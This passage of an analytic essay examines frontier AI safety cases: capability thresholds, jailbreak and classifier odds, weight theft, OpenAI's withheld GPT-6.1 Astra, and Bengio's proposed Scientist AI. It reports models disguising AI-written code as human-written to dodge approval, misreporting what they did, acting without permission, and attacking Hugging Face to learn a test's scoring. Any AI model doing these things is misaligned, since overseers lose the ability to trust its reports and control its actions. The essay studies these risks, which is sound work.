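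Lee and colleagues also include comparative arguments, in which a developer claims only that a system is no worse than some baseline. Anthropic uses one when it concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 is safe unless Opus 4.8 was already safe enough.

### Thresholds that models have crossed

Developers' own documents show how far they have already had to abandon the argument that their models are unable to cause severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In July 2025 the company began treating ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In August OpenAI announced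 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had them.

By then, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra had also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system that together let an ordinary user take full control.

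Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model rated High for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It is also rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Except for Critical cyber, the threshold definitions in the table below follow the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Latest finding | Does safety still rest on inability? |
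|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology | Help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | GPT-6.2 Astra is at this level | No |
| OpenAI: Critical, biology | Help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without people | GPT-6.2 Astra is below it | Yes |
| OpenAI: High, cyber | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026 | No |
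| OpenAI: Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | GPT-6 Astra reached it in September 2026 | No |
| OpenAI: High, self-improvement | Speed up AI research as much as a very good mid-career assistant for every researcher would | GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November 2026 | No |
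| Anthropic: CB-1 | Help people with basic training obtain and use known weapons | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having it | No |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons | Mythos 5 is near the border | Partly |
| Anthropic: cyber Tier 2 | Run whole cyber operations alone, with new methods | Mythos 5 is in Tier 1 | Partly |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Mythos 5 is below it | Yes |

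"Partly" means that Anthropic thinks the model falls short but has added safeguards anyway.

Some entries in the table record precautions that developers took without proof that a model was dangerous. Developers can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it once, but to prove that the model lacks the ability, they have to rule out every prompt, tool and form of extra training that might bring it out. As models improve, developers often lose their evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability before they have clear evidence that it is dangerous.

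Anthropic's inability argument about AI research is still fairly strong, but some of the evidence that Mythos 5 can't replace a human researcher also gives reason to trust it less. Anthropic reviewed 886 occasions when its staff used a nearly final version of the model and collected mistakes that a competent researcher would not make. On nine of those occasions, the model worked around a block when it should have stopped. In one case, the rules required two people to approve code written by an AI, and the model tried to pass the code off as a human's so that it would need only one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

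### How the safeguards could fail

Attackers may get past the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief period of testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its own jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For illustration, suppose each attempt independently has the remaining 8.5% chance of getting past the model. An attacker who tries 20 times would succeed at least once with probability

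1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

That is why neither company relies on refusals alone. If a separate classifier stops 99% of what gets past the model, the chance of success falls to 0.085 × 0.01 = 0.00085 per attempt and about 1.7% over 20 attempts. As with the two bank employees, this assumes independence, but a request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the classifier.

Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It wants to make them take so much time and effort that it can catch attackers before they use one on a large scale, and it keeps all conversations with these models for 30 days to help detect them. The approach suits crimes that take thousands of requests, such as mass fraud. It is less reassuring about weapons, because one undetected project could be enough to cause serious harm, although such a project would probably involve a long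 series of suspicious questions.

A thief who steals the weights doesn't have to get past the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a precondition for any control argument. Anthropic admits that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. This is a serious weakness, because Anthropic expects the model to help well-resourced actors, who are also the most likely to be able to steal it.

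Anthropic replies that it doesn't think such states are making this a priority, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market. The first claim is a judgement about what foreign governments want now, and they may want the model more once they have read what it can do. The second is another comparative argument, and it isn't reassuring if the other models are also easy to steal. A better reply is to make theft harder. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) among OpenAI's measures for Astra.

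Even perfect security would protect only one company's model. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and run without the original safeguards. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. That figure comes from general benchmarks, so it may understate the lag in hacking or biology, and it may be out of date. If it is roughly right, an open model will soon be able to do whatever Fable 5's classifiers block. Developers of open models could leave dangerous material out of the training data, but researchers were able to put it back cheaply in the experiments described earlier.

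The usual reply is that a delay is valuable if defenders use it. Members of Project Glasswing can look for flaws in critical software before attackers have a model as good as Mythos 5, and software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks. A three-month delay is much less useful in biology, where it can take years to develop a vaccine or get every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Anthropic also hopes its distillation classifier will slow competitors who want to copy the model. But these measures don't make the capability itself harmless. Even if Anthropic is right that releasing Fable 5 was safe, the world could still become much more dangerous once similar models are available without safeguards.

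### Who judges the case

Anthropic sets its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides whether its models pass, while competing for customers. It writes that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. It also keeps some of its evidence secret, including its measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Outsiders can't check whether a different judge would have put a model "near the border" on the other side.

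METR, an outside organization, reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's about AI research, and a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte tested the model's biological abilities. Anthropic also published findings that do little to help its sales, such as its admission about theft by states. This makes its account more credible but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

Independent tests can give quite different results from a developer's own. OpenAI reported that Astra never went after forbidden targets in a simulation where Sol did so in 56% of tests. The UK AI Security Institute used a different simulation and found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol did.

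Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read every safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. They compare this to putting the AI on trial. Part of the idea comes from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After the inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases become risk cases so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. If outside experts know a model less well than the company's staff do, that is a reason to give them better access, because the company is not a neutral judge.

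### A model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* (reporter.gr), which relays a Wall Street Journal account, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, started tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

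Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, explained the problem as a trade-off. A model should stay within its limits, but it shouldn't become lazy and give up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Customers pay for persistence, but a persistent model has more chances to exceed what its user has allowed. This is some evidence for the dilemma, since capability rose and behaviour worsened in the same model. It is only one model, though, and in OpenAI's own tests the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was both more capable and better behaved than Sol, the model before it.

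OpenAI withheld the model because it was not trustworthy enough. Classifiers that look for people trying to misuse a model are not much help here, because the user may ask for something innocent and the model may then exceed its permission or misreport what it did. OpenAI monitors its models for unauthorised actions, but it has written that such monitoring can't replace good alignment as capabilities grow. The company acted on that view by withholding the model, even though this put it at some disadvantage.

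GPT-6.1 Astra remains unreleased. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to study the causes of the problems and to use the same base for further training and new GPT-6 models. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, which may therefore descend from the model it held back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and only recently resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access.

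## A proposed AI that explains but does not act

OpenAI trains models like GPT-6.1 Astra to finish tasks, and some of that model's bad behaviour seems to have come from its persistence. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, blames such behaviour on the usual training, in which models imitate human text and developers then reward them for getting results and winning approval. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he warns that the misbehaviour could get worse as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

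Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would understand the world very well but have no goals. They mainly want to prevent a loss of human control, which they think could end in extinction. If the design worked, its safety would not depend on its being weak, so it would be a counterexample to the dilemma. But this leaves open whether anybody can build such a system, and whether it would make AI as a whole safe while other developers go on building agents.

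### A world model and an inference machine

Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals and a range of actions. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to state a probability.

The proposed AI has two parts. The world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a probability based on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. The inference machine then uses all these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

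Suppose people in a town are falling ill, and the world model gives a 70% probability to contaminated water and 30% to a virus. Somebody asks whether there will be new cases next month if everyone boils their water. Say the chance is 10% if the water is to blame and 80% if it is a virus. The inference machine combines the two:

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31

The proposed AI answers 31%, whereas a system that picked the likelier theory would answer 10%, which is far too confident. Ideally the AI's answers would be calibrated, so that about 31% of the events it gives a 31% chance would happen. Real questions involve far too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum.

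The system could also work out which experiment would best tell the theories apart. In the town, testing the water would be much more informative than counting the patients again. Human researchers would run the experiment and add the result to the data.

Its other main job would be to act as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions before the agent takes them. The guardrail would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimate the probability that an action breaks the rule under at least one of them. It would block the action if that probability was above a limit set by people. Bengio and colleagues think the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might find a way around it.

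### How training is meant to keep goals out

A language model learns to continue text, including text by liars and salesmen. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and would have to explain why they made it. The claim may be true, or the author may have wanted to sell something. The system could therefore learn a great deal about greed and deceit without learning to imitate them.

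Developers must also never reward the system for what its answers bring about. If they rewarded it whenever a published forecast came true, it might do well by predicting bank runs, because depositors who read the forecast would rush to withdraw their money. Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed set of data and carry no memory from one question to the next. Users could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

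A theory with a hidden agenda might still explain the data. Bengio and his co-authors think this is unlikely because each extra bit in a theory's description halves the initial probability the system assigns to it. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset. But this penalty applies only to theories. A goal might instead arise inside the neural network that approximates the calculation, and the network's developers might not notice.

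Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer, because the network's answers would get closer to the one correct probability for each question. They fear the opposite for agents, because a more powerful search is more likely to find loopholes in an agent's instructions. If they are right, Scientist AI would become safer from misalignment as it became more capable, which is more than most defenders of decoupling hope for.

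### LawZero's safety case

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build this system. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he had despaired about AI three years earlier, but was now very convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument for this view, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. The argument concerns the part of the system that makes predictions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that separate code, which people can inspect, would handle actions such as searching or using tools.

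The main theorem is short:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, even through a guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount. If all the networks that training might start from are grouped by accuracy, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. In a hypothetical case where R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

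Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this only as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because one flaw could produce all the errors. A predictor that underrates the harm of flattery would make the same mistake with every user, and the chance of such a flaw might be much closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the flaw came from missing data, the predictor wouldn't even count as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the same data.

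The case for a small C is that training gives the predictor no stake in what happens after it answers. Bengio and his co-authors model this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that published forecasts affect. A predictor with no stake in the outcome should treat mirror-image situations alike. If its forecasts push the number up from −3, they must push it down equally hard from +3. It therefore can't steer the number to +5, since that would require pushing up from both −3 and +3. But it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries of this kind the real world has, which the safety case doesn't analyse.

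Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors among networks of similar accuracy, but a failed search would prove little. Randomly chosen networks almost never predict well, so researchers would also struggle to find accurate ones to examine.

The guardrail has another weakness if it checks answers one at a time. Suppose it withholds any answer that would multiply the odds of a disaster by 1.02 or more, and 1,000 answers each multiply them by 1.01. Every answer would pass, but if the effects compound, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but they leave much of the detail to later work.

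They also describe what the method for labelling text must achieve but give no finished method, and they leave tests of their assumptions to future work. So the safety case gives some reason to think such a system is possible, but is far from demonstrating it. According to Be Giant's favourable article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started with $40 million in funding and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models. A guardrail as capable as the best agents would probably cost far more than $40 million. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says he wants to prove the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale.

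### Tools, services and weak goals

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a simpler proposal in 2012. He criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting "tool AI", which works out what to do but does not do it. His example was Google Maps, which shows the best route but leaves the driving to the user.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), between general ability and any single general agent. He expected general intelligence to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a chip or testing another service. Together they could do almost anything, including developing better services, but none would need broad, long-term goals. He called this idea comprehensive AI services.

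Bengio separates understanding the world from preferring one outcome to another. This goes further than Karnofsky's separation, because a tool that only gives advice could still choose its advice to influence the user.

However, a useful system may not need to be completely free of goals. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes systems that push towards a goal in familiar ways from systems that look for every possible means of achieving it. Her scale runs from a thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. A household robot could tidy up reliably by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation, with no tendency to invent strange new ways of keeping the house tidy.

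Grace thinks customers may prefer the robot with the rules. They want AI to take over some of their planning, but they don't want nasty surprises. Many employers similarly prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She admits that the market would probably still favour systems that are more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the customer.

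Her argument shows that commercial pressure need not lead all the way to a ruthless maximiser. But OpenAI's agents found a strange and harmful route when they attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test scored them, so at least some companies are already building agents well beyond the robot with its rules.

### Why developers might build agents anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen replied to the case for tool AI in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful. A person has to read a tool's advice before acting on it, so a firm whose AI trades shares by itself will beat a firm whose AI only suggests trades. He also expects agents to become more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to think about next will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it.

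So far, companies have behaved much as he predicted. According to Infobae, Bengio himself thinks most leading laboratories are still betting on agents, partly because they want quick profits and lower costs.

One reply is to compare agents with people who have equally good tools, not with people working alone. Grace points out that an AI agent that makes pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. She expects agents to keep a clear advantage in fast-moving work, while people with tools may do nearly as well at large, important tasks such as advanced science, where a short delay matters little. People may also avoid agents they can't trust. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for roughly that reason, though it released another agent within two months.

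This reply works fairly well for the research Bengio has in mind, but it is much weaker for cyber defence, where an attack may succeed before anyone has read the advice.

Bengio and his co-authors partially answer Gwern's point about learning. Scientist AI could calculate which experiment would be most informative, so it could guide its own education without being trained as an agent. But a system that selects experiments for the information they yield might also suggest tampering with the source. Bengio and his co-authors propose to exclude such plans by asking only about hypothetical worlds in which tampering can't happen. This depends on people thinking of every kind of tampering, or on the system understanding what they mean by it.

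Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can prevent this. They hope a safe alternative would make an agreement easier to reach, because countries that gave up dangerous agents could still have many of the benefits of AI. That seems reasonable for medicine and science, but a government that wants AI for war would still have to give up something it values.

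### Acting on the answers

Someone could also use an honest, goalless system to do harm, for example by asking it which false story would be most likely to start a riot. Nielsen's argument about dual use applies to such a system as much as to any other that understands the world well.

It would also be easy to turn the system into an agent. A user could write a short program that queries the system about what somebody with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and repeats the process. The system would retain nothing between queries, but the program would store the goal and a record of the exchanges. If the goal were ambitious enough, the answers might include ways to avoid being switched off, because instrumental convergence applies to the program and the system together.

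Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their main technical reply is to have a second copy of Scientist AI judge whether an answer is too dangerous to release. This copy could also check each step of an agent built from the first copy. They even suggest that such an agent, with its guardrails, might be a good starting point for building a safe one. People could at least inspect its written goal, whereas a goal that arises during ordinary training may be hidden.

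The reply helps only while the guardrail stays in place. A thief or a government that owned the system could run it without the guardrail. Bengio and his co-authors therefore also call for security, laws and international treaties. The later safety case doesn't cover misuse or agents built on the predictor.

### Whether one safe system is enough

Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if LawZero succeeded completely and nobody misused its work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that it isn't enough for one careful group to build a safe AI, because a less careful group will build a dangerous one soon afterwards. He concludes that somebody has to use AI to stop everyone else, which he calls a pivotal act. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is an AI that builds tiny machines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. An AI that could do this would be extremely dangerous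 if its aims were even slightly wrong. He thinks no act strong enough to stop the others is weak enough for an unaligned AI to perform safely.

Bengio could answer that Yudkowsky treats safety as a matter of weakness, whereas Scientist AI would be safe because it has no goals. It could be brilliant at designing defences and leave people to build them. Yudkowsky doubts that people can tell from a powerful AI's output whether following it would turn out well. An honest system could tell them, so Bengio's reply depends entirely on LawZero's case for honesty.

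Stopping dangerous AI probably doesn't require one dramatic act either. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections and export controls, none of which would have been enough alone. Plan A relies on a similar regime for AI. An honest forecaster could help by giving governments a trustworthy estimate of what would happen without an agreement, though they might not believe it. Yudkowsky would answer that nuclear controls leak, and that with superintelligence one leak might be enough for disaster. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly a single dangerous system could overpower everybody else, including people with AI of their own.

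Guardrails run into the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose LawZero's guardrail blocks 99% of the catastrophic actions that agents attempt, but the developers who adopt it account for only 80% of those attempts. The share that gets through is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

or about 21%. A perfect guardrail would reduce this only to 20%. These figures are invented, but once a guardrail works well, most of the remaining danger comes from people who don't use it.

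Bengio and colleagues concede part of Yudkowsky's point. They write that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a dangerous one, since treaties can't remove the risk entirely. They don't assume that anyone can build such an agent, and they would use Scientist AI to find out because an untrustworthy AI might hide a back door in the design.
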